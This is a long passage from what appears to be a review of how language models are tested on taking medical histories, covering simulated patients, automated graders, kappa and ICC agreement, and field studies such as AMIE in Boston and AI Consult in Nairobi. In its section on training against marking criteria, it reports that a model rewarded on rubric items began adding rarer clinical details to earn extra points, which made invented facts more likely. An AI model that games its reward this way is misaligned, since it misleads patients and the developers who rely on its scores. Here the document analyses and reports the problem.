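GPT-5.4's gain of 12.9 points is an apparent exception because it was measured against a different baseline. The first three teams gave models the complete case, including test results. Fang and colleagues gave them only an intake summary with the complaint, its duration and severity, earlier illnesses, medicines, allergies and family history, so an interview could add information. GPT-5.4's gain is some of the clearest evidence that a model's own questions and tests can improve its diagnosis, though the comparison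 doesn't separate the effect of the questions from that of the tests.

DeepSeek V4 Pro had access to the same patients and lost 34.5 points. It raised 87.8% of the must-ask topics, so poor coverage can't explain the drop. It used all the required tools in only 13.8% of cases, so it may have lost track of the answers or struggled with the command system. A diagnostic score from an automated consultation can evidently be low for reasons unrelated to medicine.

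The losses in the other rows may overstate the effect of a poor history. In *Hx2Dx*, the complete case includes biopsies and other tests that can practically establish the diagnosis, so part of the loss comes from failing to order the right test. Memory may also inflate the scores for complete cases. Sanghvi and colleagues found that GPT-4o correctly diagnosed 92.0% of the published case reports in their collection from the full text, compared with 31.7% of another set of hard cases. They suspect that the reports were in GPT-4o's training data, and a memorised report is harder for a model to recognise when the details arrive one answer at a time.

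*Hx2Dx* includes a transcript swap like the one Google ran with AMIE. When each model diagnosed from its own interviews, GLM 5.3 Flash was the most accurate. The other six models then diagnosed from GLM 5.3 Flash's interviews, with its diagnoses removed, and all six were more accurate than they had been with their own. Llama 4 Scout's accuracy rose from 23.6% to 48.0%, and GPT-6 Luna's rose from 47.4% to 56.3%, slightly above GLM 5.3 Flash's. AMIE, by contrast, had done about as well from the physicians' interviews as from its own.

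The researchers conclude that weaker models fail mainly at gathering evidence. That is probably right, but the swap gave those models more than evidence. The transcripts included GLM 5.3 Flash's written interpretations of scans and other images, and its questions hinted at what it suspected. GLM 5.3 Flash also ordered far more tests than any other model, so its advantage may have come more from the tests than from the history. Swapping only the conversation with the patient would test the role of history-taking more directly.

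All these *Hx2Dx* figures include partly correct diagnoses, such as the right type of disease without the exact cause. GLM 5.3 Flash's 54.4% consists of 36.6% fully correct and 17.8% partly correct diagnoses.

### Limiting the number of questions

In *Hx2Dx*, interviews that ended in a wrong diagnosis were no shorter than those that ended in a correct one, and for most models they were slightly longer. Asking more questions can be a sign that a model is struggling to reach a diagnosis, but most scoring keys still reward it.

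Three neurosurgeons in Japan designed a benchmark to address this problem. *Japanese Stroke LLM Evaluation* (Masuda, Yatsushiro and colleagues, 2026) allows the model at most 20 questions, each on a single item, and deducts points for jargon and for asking several unrelated things at once. The model must also stop asking questions and act when a patient may need a clot-dissolving drug immediately. Half the marks are for the history and half for the tests and treatment that follow. Any mistake that could directly threaten the patient's life reduces that half of the score to zero, so good marks for routine questions can't make up for it.

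One neurosurgeon ran this benchmark by hand, playing the patient and marking the answers in all ten cases for 18 models. Only Claude Fable 5 (87.4%) and Claude Opus 4.7 (80.3%) reached the required 80% without a life-threatening mistake. Eleven models made a total of 17 such mistakes. In four of these, the model proposed the clot-dissolving drug at the Western dose, which differs from the Japanese one. If the case had been translated from an American one and marked with an American key, that dose would have counted as correct.

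Even with the 20-question limit, models that asked more questions tended to get higher marks for the history, with a correlation of 0.65 across 16 models in the non-emergency cases. Some models stopped too soon, most clearly Gemini 3.1 Pro. But asking many questions didn't guarantee a high mark. Qwen3-Max used all 20 and got 61.0% for the history, while Kimi K2.6 averaged 16.5 and got 52.5%. Individual scores are uncertain because the test used ten cases, one run per model and one marker who knew which model was answering.

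A limit on questions works best with a scoring key that gives discriminating questions more points than routine ones. Suppose a model may ask only six questions at the chest-pain station. One model asks the five discriminating questions and one routine one, and another asks six routine ones. On the plain checklist, both score 6 out of 12. If discriminating questions earn three points and routine ones earn one, the first model scores 16 out of 22 and the second scores 6.

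Another way to discourage excess is to penalise it. *CP-Env* (2025), a benchmark set in a simulated hospital, divides the number of tests that appear in both the model's orders and the reference case by the number that appear in either. If a patient needed four tests and the model ordered those four plus four others, it would score 4/8. The same formula would work for questions, although it would also penalise a reasonable question that the case writer hadn't thought of.

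### Training a model on the marking criteria

Developers can use a marking scheme to train a model as well as to test it. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many attempts, a program scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring behaviour more likely. *Baichuan-M3* (2026) describes a Chinese medical model that learned to interview simulated patients in this way. Each criterion has a weight from −10 to 10, with negative weights for things the model should not do, and a language model decides whether the response meets it. The reward is

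*R* = (Σ*wᵢaᵢ* + *N*) / Σ|*wᵢ*|

where *wᵢ* is the weight of a criterion, *aᵢ* is 1 if the response meets it and 0 if not, and *N* is the total size of the negative weights. Adding *N* keeps the reward between 0 and 1.

Suppose the chest-pain case has three criteria: asking about effort (8 points), asking about allergies (2) and wrongly reassuring the patient (−10). A model that asks about effort and does nothing else on the list gets (8 + 10)/20, or 0.9. One that asks both questions and then wrongly reassures the patient gets 0.5, and so does one that says nothing. The reward is useful for ranking attempts during training, but a score of 0.5 doesn't mean the consultation was half as good as it should have been.

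The developers had trained an earlier version of the model mainly on such criteria. Once it met the common ones, it began adding rarer clinical details that could earn the last few points, which made invented facts more likely. The developers then added a second check that looks up individual medical claims in reliable sources. Students who memorise considerate phrases for a Korean CPX similarly tailor their answers to the marking criteria, but a model goes through far more practice cases than any student and can find many more ways to raise its score.

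*Baichuan-M3* reports scores of 74.9 for questioning, 72.1 for choosing tests and 74.4 for diagnosis on ScanBench, an OSCE-like benchmark that the developers built themselves. These scores are higher than those of GPT-5.2 and the human experts. They show that the training worked by the developers' own standards, but they are weaker evidence that the model takes a better history than a doctor, because the same team chose what counts as a good history for both the training and the test.

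MedSP1000 offers an outside check, with criteria that American medical educators wrote for students. Liang and colleagues tested two specialised medical models on it, including Baichuan-M3, and both scored 40.0% or less, at least 20 points below GPT-5.5. This doesn't contradict Baichuan-M3's ScanBench result, because MedSP1000 covers much more than history-taking and GPT-5.5 is newer than the model that Baichuan-M3 beat. But anyone who had seen only the ScanBench scores would probably have expected Baichuan-M3 to do better.

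In a small experiment, Fang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B to imitate 1,235 interviews in which stronger models had passed every requirement, then tested it on 50 other KlinikeBench cases. After training, the model asked about 77.5% of the must-ask topics, up from 39.7%, and used all the required tools in 33% of cases, up from 3%. Its diagnostic accuracy rose much less, from 26% to 39%, so imitation evidently taught it what a complete interview looks like faster than it taught it to diagnose.

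Next they compared two rewards for reinforcement learning. One was *D*, which is 1 for a correct diagnosis and 0 for a wrong one. The other was (2*D* + *W* + *A* + *H*)/5, which also gives credit for using the tools and raising the topics. After 30 rounds of training, the model with the diagnosis-only reward got 44% of diagnoses right and raised 76.8% of the topics. The one with the combined reward got 42% right and raised 73.1%. Rewarding the model for raising topics hadn't led it to raise more of them, but with 50 test cases and so little training, the experiment can't show which reward is better.

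A longer comparison of the two rewards would be worth running, because the choice of reward would change what the scores mean. If a model is rewarded only for its diagnoses and still starts to ask more of the must-ask questions, that suggests the questions help. If it is rewarded for asking them, a high coverage score shows only that the training succeeded, and its diagnoses become the more informative result. The 50 test cases also came from the same clinicians, with the same commands and style of key, so they can't show whether the trained model would ask good questions at a station written by someone else.

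## Tests of the simulated patient and the automated grader

Automated benchmarks are only as reliable as the language models that play the patient and do the grading. Most of the evidence on how often these models make mistakes comes from medical schools, which have built similar programs to train students.

### How the two programs can distort a score

At the invented chest-pain station, the patient program should mention the stairs only when the model asks what brings the pain on. Suppose the model says "Tell me about the pain" and the program replies that it comes on with effort and is unrelated to meals or breathing. The model now has the answers to three of the five discriminating questions without having asked any of them, and its diagnosis will probably be better than its questioning warranted. A strict grader gives no marks for those questions, but if a lenient grader credits all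 three, the program's error and the grader's error together give the model a good history-taking score for one vague request.

An invented fact is more likely to lower the score. If the program adds that the pain is worse after meals, a careful interviewer may follow that up and reach the wrong diagnosis. If the simulated patient complains of "exertional chest tightness", the model doesn't have to translate a lay description into medical terms, as a doctor normally would. And if the program understands every question perfectly, a model can ask four things in one long sentence and still get all the answers, when many real patients would answer only the last.

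A grader can miss a question because the wording is unexpected, for instance if the model asks how the man manages on hills. It can also favour long answers, which give it more text in which to find each item. Errors by the simulated patient or the grader do the most harm when they depend on how a model interviews or writes, because they can then change which model scores highest.

### Do patient programs answer like people?

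In *Human or LLM as Standardized Patients?*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) found almost no difference in quality between the answers of human standardised patients and those of EasyMED, a program that simulates patients. They took 58 cases from two training manuals, each with a dialogue between a doctor and a human standardised patient, and put the doctor's questions to EasyMED. GPT-4o then scored both sets of answers on eight criteria, including whether they fitted the case and disclosed only what the doctor had asked about. The human patients scored 97.33 out of 100 and EasyMED scored 96.98.

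To check the scoring, two clinicians rated 30 samples, and their average ratings correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.79. But GPT-4o's scores for those samples averaged 78.5, so the check is weak evidence that GPT-4o can distinguish two performances that both score about 97. Dialogues printed in a manual are also probably tidier than what an actor says in an examination. The biggest limitation is that the doctor's questions were fixed, so a misleading answer from EasyMED could not send the interview in the wrong direction, as it could in a benchmark.

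Another way to test realism is to ask people whether a patient is a human or a program. Hosseinpourkhoshkbari, Muttreja and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Spot the Virtual Patient (VP)?*, had GPT-4o play patients with respiratory complaints and showed 50 psychology undergraduates ten of its dialogues and ten human ones. The students correctly identified 81% of the human dialogues but only 42% of the program's. The researchers describe the 42% as below chance and say it meets the classical criterion for passing a Turing test.

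The students tended to guess "human", but they did so more often for the human dialogues (81%) than for the program's (58%), so they could tell the two apart to some extent. A hint that computers sound more formal and avoid "um" raised overall accuracy from 55% to 68%. People who train actors for these examinations might do better still. Resident doctors played the human patients, so a program that sounds like them doesn't necessarily sound like a real patient.

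In the same study, two expert reviewers coded 1,094 exchanges for errors. They found invented content in 2.8% of the program's answers, and omissions and needless repetitions in about 0.3% each. An interview had about 52 exchanges, so that is one or two inventions per interview. The reviewers had no category for volunteering information. In one of the published dialogues, the doctor asks whether the patient is bringing up any sputum. The program says yes, then adds that the sputum has changed from clear to yellow or green and that there is more of it than before. The answer is accurate and relevant, but a checklist might well have separate items for colour and amount.

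*Development and Prospective Validation of CPX-MATE*, from Yonsei University in Seoul, reports on a system that plays a patient by voice and marks recordings of clinical performance examinations. Sixty senior students each spent 12 minutes with a virtual patient who had acute pancreatitis, an inflammation of the pancreas. Half used a version that cost $0.78 a session, and the other half used one that cost $0.12. The researchers counted answers that missed the point of the question, volunteered too much information, stepped out of the role or departed from the script.

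The more expensive version made such errors in 1.77% of exchanges, or about one per interview, and the cheaper one in 9.43%, or about five per interview. Neither departed from the script. One student complained that they had asked only whether the patient drank and smoked, but were also told how much and how often. Anyone planning thousands of automated consultations might choose the cheaper kind of model to save money, which could raise the error rate fivefold.

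Human actors also make mistakes. The actors in Nolan and Burke's *Large language model evaluation and feedback of transcribed simulated physician-patient verbal interactions* (2026) averaged about one error per encounter. Liu, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Development and Validation of a Large Language Model–Based System*, found that 98–99% of their patient program's answers were correct. Students asked 77 to 110 questions per interview, so the program also made about one or two mistakes each time. The two studies define errors differently, but a good patient program seems to be about as accurate as a trained actor. Nolan and Burke removed the actors' mistakes and the affected items before marking. In an automated benchmark, such mistakes go uncorrected unless the designers add a check.

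It is harder to establish whether a simulated patient discloses facts only when asked. The best evidence is in Bonzi, Bourgeade and colleagues (2026), *A French OSCE Dialogue Dataset and Controllable Virtual Patient System*, where a language model played both the doctor and the patient. When the doctor was instructed to cover all the marking criteria, the patient program disclosed 52% of the facts on its sheet. The figure fell to 24% when the doctor was given half the criteria, and to 18% with a quarter. A program that recited its history unprompted would have disclosed about the same amount each time.

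Bonzi and colleagues also recorded 240 practice examinations in which medical students played every role, including the patient. Six people without medical training tried to distinguish recorded dialogues from generated ones and were right in 14 of 24 attempts. The 95% confidence interval is about 39% to 76%, so they may have been guessing or had a moderate ability to tell the difference. The student patients disclosed 44% of their facts, compared with the program's 52%. The researchers treat more disclosure as better, but their measure does not penalize a patient for disclosing too much.

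### How closely graders match examiners

Zhang, Daniels and colleagues (2026), in *AI for Clinical Competency Assessment*, reviewed 21 studies of 20 AI patient systems that score students. Researchers most often assessed history-taking, usually with a checklist. Some studies never compared the automatic scores with human ones, and those that did had mixed results. Several found strong agreement, but in a study of pharmacy counselling, correlations between automatic and human scores ranged from slightly below zero to 0.72 and were weaker where the marker had to infer something.

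The review also found examples of inflated scores. ChatGPT gave students average marks of 24 or 28 out of 30 for breaking bad news, depending on its instructions, while teachers gave them 17. In another study, models marked about 12 percentage points higher than experts until the researchers adjusted the scores.

Many of these studies use the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), which is 1 when two markers give identical marks. Unlike an ordinary correlation, the usual version falls if one marker is consistently harsher. With minimal instructions, Liu and colleagues' grader gave marks for a case of frequent urination that had a correlation of 0.77 with the teachers' marks but an ICC of only 0.41. It ranked the students fairly similarly to the teachers but was probably consistently harsher or more lenient. A constant difference would have little effect on a ranking of models, but it could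 change whether a model passes.

Liu and colleagues then split complicated items into simple ones and required the grader to quote the words that earned each point. A separate check confirmed that each quotation was in the transcript, which is a sensible way to prevent credit for questions nobody asked. The ICC rose to 0.92 for frequent urination and from 0.50 to 0.97 for a harder case of abdominal pain. However, they had spent two months refining the system on the same three cases, so it might do less well on a new one.

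Nolan and Burke had two general-purpose models, ChatGPT-4o and Gemini 3 Pro, mark 12 encounters between third-year students and actors on a chest-pain case. Neither model was tuned to the case. One physician marked the same encounters. The marking sheet had 74 items, 55 on history-taking and 19 on the student's assessment, plan and advice to the patient. On the history-taking items, agreement with the physician, measured by kappa, was 0.89 for both models. On the other 19, it was 0.62 for ChatGPT and 0.64 for Gemini.

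The published figures imply that, per student, each model disagreed with the physician on about three of the 55 history items and about three of the other 19. The diagnostic reasoning items are among the other 19, so a single agreement figure for all 74 would overstate how well the models mark reasoning. Only one physician graded the students, so the study can't show whether two physicians would have agreed more closely on those 19 items. The models also worked from transcripts that one physician had typed and another had verified, and most schools couldn't prepare transcripts that carefully.

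Agreement was lower in a larger study in Beijing. Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Model–Based Automated Scoring*, had 92 students at Peking Union Medical College Hospital interview a virtual patient by voice about fever, diarrhoea or a cough. DeepSeek-V3 and one of ten faculty members marked each interview. The ICC was 0.54 for information gathering, scored on about 40 checklist items, and 0.29 for communication. The communication scale included clinical reasoning and the appropriateness of the questions, so here too the grader and the examiners agreed less where marking required more judgement.

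Nearly all the students did well (the median mark was 93 from the grader and 94 from the faculty), and a narrow spread of ability lowers the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC). Correcting for this raised the ICC for the total mark from 0.51 to about 0.72. After accounting for the grader's marks and the case, differences in strictness between examiners explained 37% of the remaining variation in faculty total marks and 52% in their communication marks. Some of the grader's apparent error therefore comes from differences between examiners.

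In Gao and colleagues' results, faculty marks exceeded the grader's by the most at the bottom of the range. The lowest faculty mark was 84, while the grader's lowest was 77. This suggests that the grader was relatively harsh on weaker students, although the paper describes it as relatively generous to them.

Hirosawa (2026), in *Agreement Between Reasoning-Oriented Generative AI Models and Clinical Educators*, found that two models graded much more harshly than clinical educators and showed almost no agreement with them. GPT-5.2 Thinking and Gemini 3.0 Pro marked 40 Japanese transcripts from 20 residents on a six-point scale. Two educators marked the same transcripts independently and then agreed on a joint score. The educators' average was 5.18, compared with 4.09 for Gemini and 3.68 for GPT-5.2. On this scale, 5 is the lowest score that means a resident can work without direct supervision.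 The overall ICC with the educators' scores was 0.22 for Gemini and 0.04 for GPT-5.2, and Hirosawa advises against using either model as a standalone evaluator under the conditions tested.

Those conditions were unfavourable because each model marked each transcript only once, without examples of marked work, and how much supervision a resident needs depends partly on local custom. In an earlier study from the same university, Yokose (2025) found that ChatGPT-4 gave higher marks than physicians in several areas. The examinees were different, but the two results suggest that a correction for inflated scores may fail when the model changes.

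### What a high agreement figure can hide

The formula for kappa, the statistic that Nolan and Burke used, is

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of items on which the two graders agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would be expected to agree if each ticked as many boxes as they actually did, but at random.

Suppose an examiner and an automated grader each mark 100 students on ten checklist items. Nine items cover routine questions, and the two markers agree on every one, ticking 600 boxes and leaving 300 empty. The tenth item asks whether the student gave a sound reason for suspecting a heart problem. Each marker ticks it for 50 students, but they agree on only 50 of the 100, the rate expected by chance.

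| Items | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Nine routine questions | 100% | 1.00 |
| One item on reasoning | 50% | 0.00 |
| All ten together | 95% | 0.89 |

For all ten items, each marker ticks 650 of 1,000 boxes, so *p*ₑ is 0.65² + 0.35², or 0.545, and kappa is (0.95 − 0.545)/0.455, or 0.89. A reader who saw only this overall kappa would think the grader was excellent, although it is useless on the one item about reasoning. A study of history-taking that Zhang and Daniels's review covers had a similar but less extreme result. GPT-4 and a human marker had an overall kappa of 0.83 across 45 categories, but kappa was below 0.6 in several of them, including some that rarely came up.

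The Yonsei researchers report Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently from kappa. Their grader scored 0.916 against both a professor who marked live and a resident who marked from video, but this is not comparable with a kappa of 0.89. If 95% of students complete an item and a grader ticks it for everybody, kappa is 0 because the grader has not identified any omissions, while AC1 is about 0.95. AC1 does avoid the misleadingly low values that kappa can give, such as those for the physicians in the study by Boulet and colleagues.

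The grader in CPX-MATE did very well on most of its 45 items. But its agreement with the professor (AC1) was only 0.25 on whether the student had explored the patient's deeper worries, while the professor and the resident agreed at 0.94. It was 0.64 on whether the student had checked that the patient understood, while the two doctors agreed completely. These are failures of the grader, because the doctors agreed with each other on both items. Two such items barely change an overall figure based on 45. Agreement was perfect on whether the student explained the possible causes, but a student could meet that item without the explanation making sense.

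### Agreement on the wrong criteria

Even a grader that matched the examiner on every item would only reproduce the examiner's marks. With the plain checklist at the chest-pain station, both would score the novice above the experienced doctor. Their agreement would show that the grader can apply the checklist, but not whether the checklist measures skill in taking a history. Gao and colleagues likewise note that agreement is one kind of evidence for validity, and that the content of the criteria and the consequences of using them need separate study.

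Success among students who practise with a grader is also weak evidence. According to Asia Business Daily's *Yonsei College of Medicine Develops AI for Medical Licensing Exam*, 42 of 43 graduating students chose to prepare with CPX-MATE, for an average of 16 hours each, and all 42 passed. The report mentions no comparison group. About 95% of applicants passed the skills test in its first year, and at that rate all 42 students would pass roughly one time in eight even if the program didn't help.

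These studies checked the graders against examiners on interviews by students and residents, but benchmarks use the graders to mark language models, which write longer and tidier messages. For the Yonsei grader, the study's reporting checklist, *Minimum items for the transparent reporting of clinical studies*, specifies recordings with human standardised patients, so the agreement figures also don't cover interviews with the system's own virtual patient.

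Bonzi and colleagues warn that their grader may give higher marks to text in the style of a model than to real speech with its hesitations. The grader agreed well with human evaluators on simple stations with a patient and no documents (ICC 0.85), but less well across all stations (ICC 0.41). All of those dialogues were between students. None of these studies measured whether length alone raises a mark. Researchers could test this by having physicians mark a set of model interviews, then padding the model's messages without adding questions and running the grader again.

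## Whether examination-style scores predict results with real people

A benchmark could have a faithful patient program and an accurate grader and still poorly predict how a system performs with real patients. Inferring performance in the clinic from test scores is the extrapolation step in Kane's framework. Researchers in Canada checked this step for doctors by following thousands of examinees into practice. No comparable study of language models seems to exist. Some researchers have compared many models on tasks that mostly don't involve real patients, and others have followed a single system into a clinic.

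### A correlation of 0.59

Kim and Yoon (2025), in *Questioning Our Questions*, collected 702 results for 85 language models from 168 published studies, each of which had compared at least three models on a clinical task. They then checked whether models that ranked higher on standard benchmarks also ranked higher on these tasks. The multiple-choice benchmark MedQA was the best predictor, with a Spearman correlation of 0.59. (Spearman's correlation compares two rankings, and 1 means they are identical.)

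They also report a Kendall's tau of 0.52, which is easier to interpret because it is based on counting pairs of models. Ignoring ties, the model with the higher MedQA score also did better on the clinical task in about 76% of pairs, or (1 + 0.52)/2, compared with 50% for guessing. That is good enough for deciding which models to try first, but it doesn't show whether the better model is good enough for patients.

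Written cases, quizzes and board examinations supplied 78% of the results, and 66% came from multiple-choice questions, so Kim and Yoon's description of the tasks as "real-world clinical performance" is generous. The 0.59 is largely a correlation between MedQA and other written tests. It was highest for board examinations, the tasks most like MedQA, at 0.76, and fell to 0.54 for written cases. By type of task, it was 0.70 for diagnosis, 0.52 for answering patients' questions and 0.48 for managing a patient's care overall, though the last two figures come from only seven and 14 tasks respectively.

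General ability is the obvious confounder, because newer and larger models tend to do better at almost everything, so almost any two tests will rank them similarly. GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, had a correlation of 0.54 with the clinical tasks, nearly as high as MedQA's, and a programming test had a correlation of 0.52. To show that MedQA's medical content adds much, researchers would have to compare models of similar general ability. MedQA's correlation with the clinical tasks would probably be a good deal lower among those models.

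The figure is also less precise than one might expect from 702 results. Studies compared an average of 3.6 models per task, and with three models and no ties a Spearman correlation can only be 1, 0.5, −0.5 or −1. About 42% of the medical benchmark scores were missing, so Kim and Yoon estimated them from the models' other scores. This probably introduced little error, since the method was off by about two points on average when they tested it on scores they had hidden.

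For clinical performance examinations, the bigger gap is that Kim and Yoon's analysis includes no interview scores as predictors, because they could not find enough results on newer benchmarks such as MedQA-CS, the OSCE-style test. Alaa and colleagues cited a comparison of MedQA with real hospital notes, which was closer to practice and found almost no relationship, but it covered only seven models.

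### Knowledge tests and practice tests

*Knowledge-Practice Performance Gap in Clinical Large Language Models*, a 2025 systematic review from Hallym University in South Korea, sorted 39 medical benchmarks into 21 that test knowledge, 15 that test practice and three that test both. Leading models scored 84–90% on knowledge tests in the style of the US licensing examination, compared with 45–69% on practice tests.

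The reviewers call this a gap between knowledge and clinical competence, but the two ranges come from different benchmarks with different scoring rules. The practice figures include 46% on a set of diagnostic cases, 70% on tasks in a simulated records system and 60% on HealthBench, which scores conversations against criteria written by physicians. Meeting 60% of those criteria is not obviously worse than answering 90% of multiple-choice questions correctly, just as a student who scores 60% on a checklist may be above average. The reviewers acknowledge that the benchmarks were too different to pool.

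The review cites a more convincing comparison, which used the same cases in two formats. Accuracy fell from 82% when models were given written cases to 62.7% when they had to get the facts through conversation. But both formats are tests, so the drop does not show how models perform with real patients. The review also cites a count of 761 language model evaluations, only 5% of which used data from real patient care.

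### Members of the public with a chatbot

The University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) describes a randomised trial, published in *Nature Medicine*, that put untrained people in the position of the patient-actor. Andrew Bean and colleagues gave scenarios written by doctors to 1,298 people in the UK. One was about a young man with a severe headache after a night out, and another was about a new mother who was constantly breathless and exhausted. Participants had to say what might be wrong and what to do, such as seeing a GP or going to hospital. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and a control group used whatever they normally would, such as a search engine.

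Scimex's *Medical decision-making not improved by AI chatbots* gives the main results:

| | Relevant condition identified | Correct course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the same models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

People who used a chatbot did no better than the control group, although anyone who had seen only the 94.9% score would have expected the chatbots to help a great deal.

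Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations to find out what went wrong. Participants often gave the models incomplete or incorrect information, and the models sometimes gave misleading answers. Slight changes in a question's wording could also change the advice. *Почему ИИ не подскажет вам правильный диагноз, хотя знает больше врачей* (2026), a Russian article on the trial from Hi-News.ru, reports that the chatbot often mentioned the right condition but the user didn't notice or remember it.

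Information was therefore lost both when people described their symptoms to the model and when they interpreted its answers. A clinical examination can detect some of the first loss, because a model that doesn't ask about exertion won't be told about symptoms that come on when climbing stairs. It usually misses the second, because a grader reads the model's list of diagnoses directly. A list with the right condition in fourth place counts as a success under recall at 5, but the patient still has to work out which of the five to worry about.

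Bean and colleagues also concluded that simulated users did not predict the problems real users had. Simulated users work from a written case, as the participants did, so access to the facts can't fully explain the difference. Simulated users probably pass on the relevant facts more reliably, while people leave some out because they don't know which ones matter.

Scoring only the diagnosis would also miss a weakness shown in the table. Even when tested without people, the models identified the condition 95% of the time but chose the right course of action only 56% of the time.

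These results may not apply directly to systems such as AMIE. The participants weren't ill, and someone in pain may try harder to describe it, or may leave out more. The models date from 2024 or earlier and were general-purpose chatbots, not systems built to take a history. A system that asks good questions could recover much of what people forget to mention, but it would still have to explain its conclusions well enough for people to act on them.

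### AMIE with patients in Boston

Google's AMIE, which outscored physicians in typed consultations with actors, has since taken histories from real patients. Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues tested a newer version, built on Gemini 2.5, at a primary care practice in Boston between April and November 2025 (*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, 2026). Alphabet, Google's parent company, paid for the study. *The Lancet* published it in October 2026, according to Google's announcement (Schaekermann, *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships*, 2026).

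Patients with an urgent-care appointment typed their answers to AMIE up to five days beforehand. AMIE conducted the whole interview and then told the patient the possible diagnoses, as topics to raise at the appointment. A physician watched every conversation live on a shared screen, with instructions to stop it if the patient was at risk, became very distressed or asked to stop, or if AMIE might cause harm. The clinician who saw the patient got the transcript and a summary.

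Of 114 patients who started, 100 finished the conversation and 98 also attended the appointment. The supervising physicians never stopped a conversation. They commented three times, once to rule out a possible emergency, once to explain when to seek emergency care, and once because AMIE had described a past operation as upcoming. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reports that physicians corrected or added to up to six conversations.

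None of the 100 conversations was stopped, which is encouraging but compatible with a true stop rate of about 3%. The practice had also excluded pregnant patients, those with mental health complaints and those whom triage staff thought needed emergency care. None of the patients who took part turned out to need emergency care, so the study couldn't show whether AMIE would recognise a heart attack in a real patient and send them to hospital.

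Eight weeks later, three physicians worked out each patient's final diagnosis from the medical records, without seeing AMIE's output. AMIE's first diagnosis matched theirs, exactly or very closely, in 55 of 98 cases (56%, 95% confidence interval about 46% to 66%). A matching diagnosis was among AMIE's first three in 75% of cases and among its first seven in 90%.

These results suggest that AMIE can produce useful diagnostic lists from real interviews, but the study had no baseline using only the patient's complaint to show how much the interviews contributed. An automated analysis of AMIE's working notes offers limited evidence. In conversations that ended with a correct diagnosis, AMIE's list was already much more accurate after the first turn than in the other conversations, and it kept improving, while in the others more questions didn't make the list more accurate.

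Another weakness is that no test confirmed the reference diagnosis in 52 of the 98 cases, often because the illness went away. The clinicians who made those diagnoses may have read AMIE's list first, since they had looked at its output in 44 of the 60 cases for which they returned a survey. If AMIE suggested sinusitis and the clinician then wrote down sinusitis, their agreement is weak evidence that AMIE was right. AMIE's accuracy was somewhat higher in the unconfirmed cases, but the difference was not significant, and those illnesses may have been easier to recognise. Accuracy was still high in the 46 cases with a confirming test.

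### Did the simulated results carry over?

Physicians who read the Boston transcripts rated AMIE's conversations even more highly than raters had in the earlier studies with actors. Patients, however, gave lower ratings than the actors had, and they rated AMIE lower than the physicians did on all four qualities that both groups judged, including empathy. Fewer than half the patients felt that AMIE would keep their information confidential or that it seemed honest.

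The fall probably has more to do with who gave the ratings than with the change of version, since a newer version would be expected to get better ratings from patients. Brodeur and colleagues suggest that the fall may reflect "fundamental limitations" of simulated examinations. An actor has no private medical history to protect and won't have to live with the advice. The comparison is confounded because AMIE also had to leave treatment to the clinician in Boston, but it is some of the only direct evidence on whether actors' ratings predict patients' ratings.

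AMIE's diagnostic lead over physicians did not appear in Boston either. Physicians who compared the lists of diagnoses without knowing their source found no significant difference in quality between AMIE's and the clinicians'. They rated the clinicians' plans as more practical and better value for money, and found no significant difference in safety.

This time the clinicians could talk to the patient, examine them and read past records, and many had also read AMIE's interview. The result compares AMIE alone with a clinician who has all this information, which is arguably the comparison that matters for replacing clinicians with AMIE. It can't show who would do better with the same information, and a study of 98 patients could have missed a moderate difference in either direction.

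Clinicians found AMIE's output helpful for preparation in 33 of the 44 cases where they had read it. But every patient in the study talked to AMIE, so it is unknown whether they fared better than they would have without it. Brodeur and colleagues cite earlier work in which having patients give their history to a language model before seeing a specialist made the consultations more efficient.

### OpenAI's assistant in Nairobi

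The largest prospective studies tested AI that advises clinicians and never talks to patients. Penda Health runs primary care clinics in Nairobi, where most patients see a clinical officer with a three-year diploma. Its AI Consult tool, which runs on OpenAI's GPT-4o, reads the notes as the clinical officer types them and shows a green, yellow or red signal. If the signal is red, the officer must read a warning before continuing.

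Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, compared visits with and without an AI decision support tool, 39,849 in total. Most of the team came from Penda and OpenAI. Independent physicians who reviewed the notes found 32% fewer errors in history-taking with the tool, 16% fewer in diagnosis and 13% fewer in treatment. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% of the others said they weren't feeling better, but the difference was not significant. GPT-4.1's ratings of the visits showed larger benefits than the physicians' ratings did, including 22% fewer treatment errors.

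A randomised trial followed in 2026. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool and analysed 9,347 of their patients. Experts judged that the main outcome, treatment failure within 14 days, occurred in 2.2% of patients whose clinician had the tool and 2.0% of the others.

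After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment probably reversed the direction of the result because the two groups were spread very unevenly across clinics. At one clinic, 1,088 patients saw a clinician with the tool and 401 saw one without it, while at another, 90 did and 585 didn't. In absolute terms, the tool could have prevented up to 13 failures per 1,000 patients or caused one extra.

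The notes did improve. Experts who reviewed 2,000 visits were more likely to judge the recorded diagnosis (odds ratio 1.74) and treatment plan (1.71) appropriate when the clinician had the tool. University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* presents this as better decision-making. That may be right, but the tool comments on what clinicians write, so some of the gain could reflect better note-taking. The same could be true of the 32% fall in history-taking errors, since a clinician who gets a reminder may ask another question or may just write down an answer that would otherwise have gone unrecorded.

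In Nairobi, measures much like those in clinical examinations improved without a detectable change in patient outcomes. About 98% of patients in each group avoided treatment failure, which left little room for improvement, so the result doesn't make the measures worthless. But researchers can't assume that a better consultation score will produce a measurable benefit.

In early testing in Penda's busy clinics, the tool gave too many red warnings about questions missing from the history. Korom and colleagues describe the missing items as not unreasonable, but recording all of them would have required too big a change in how the clinicians worked, so Penda relaxed the threshold for these warnings. The median consultation in the later trial lasted 11 minutes, about as long as a Korean CPX station.

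### What a clinic adds to a written case

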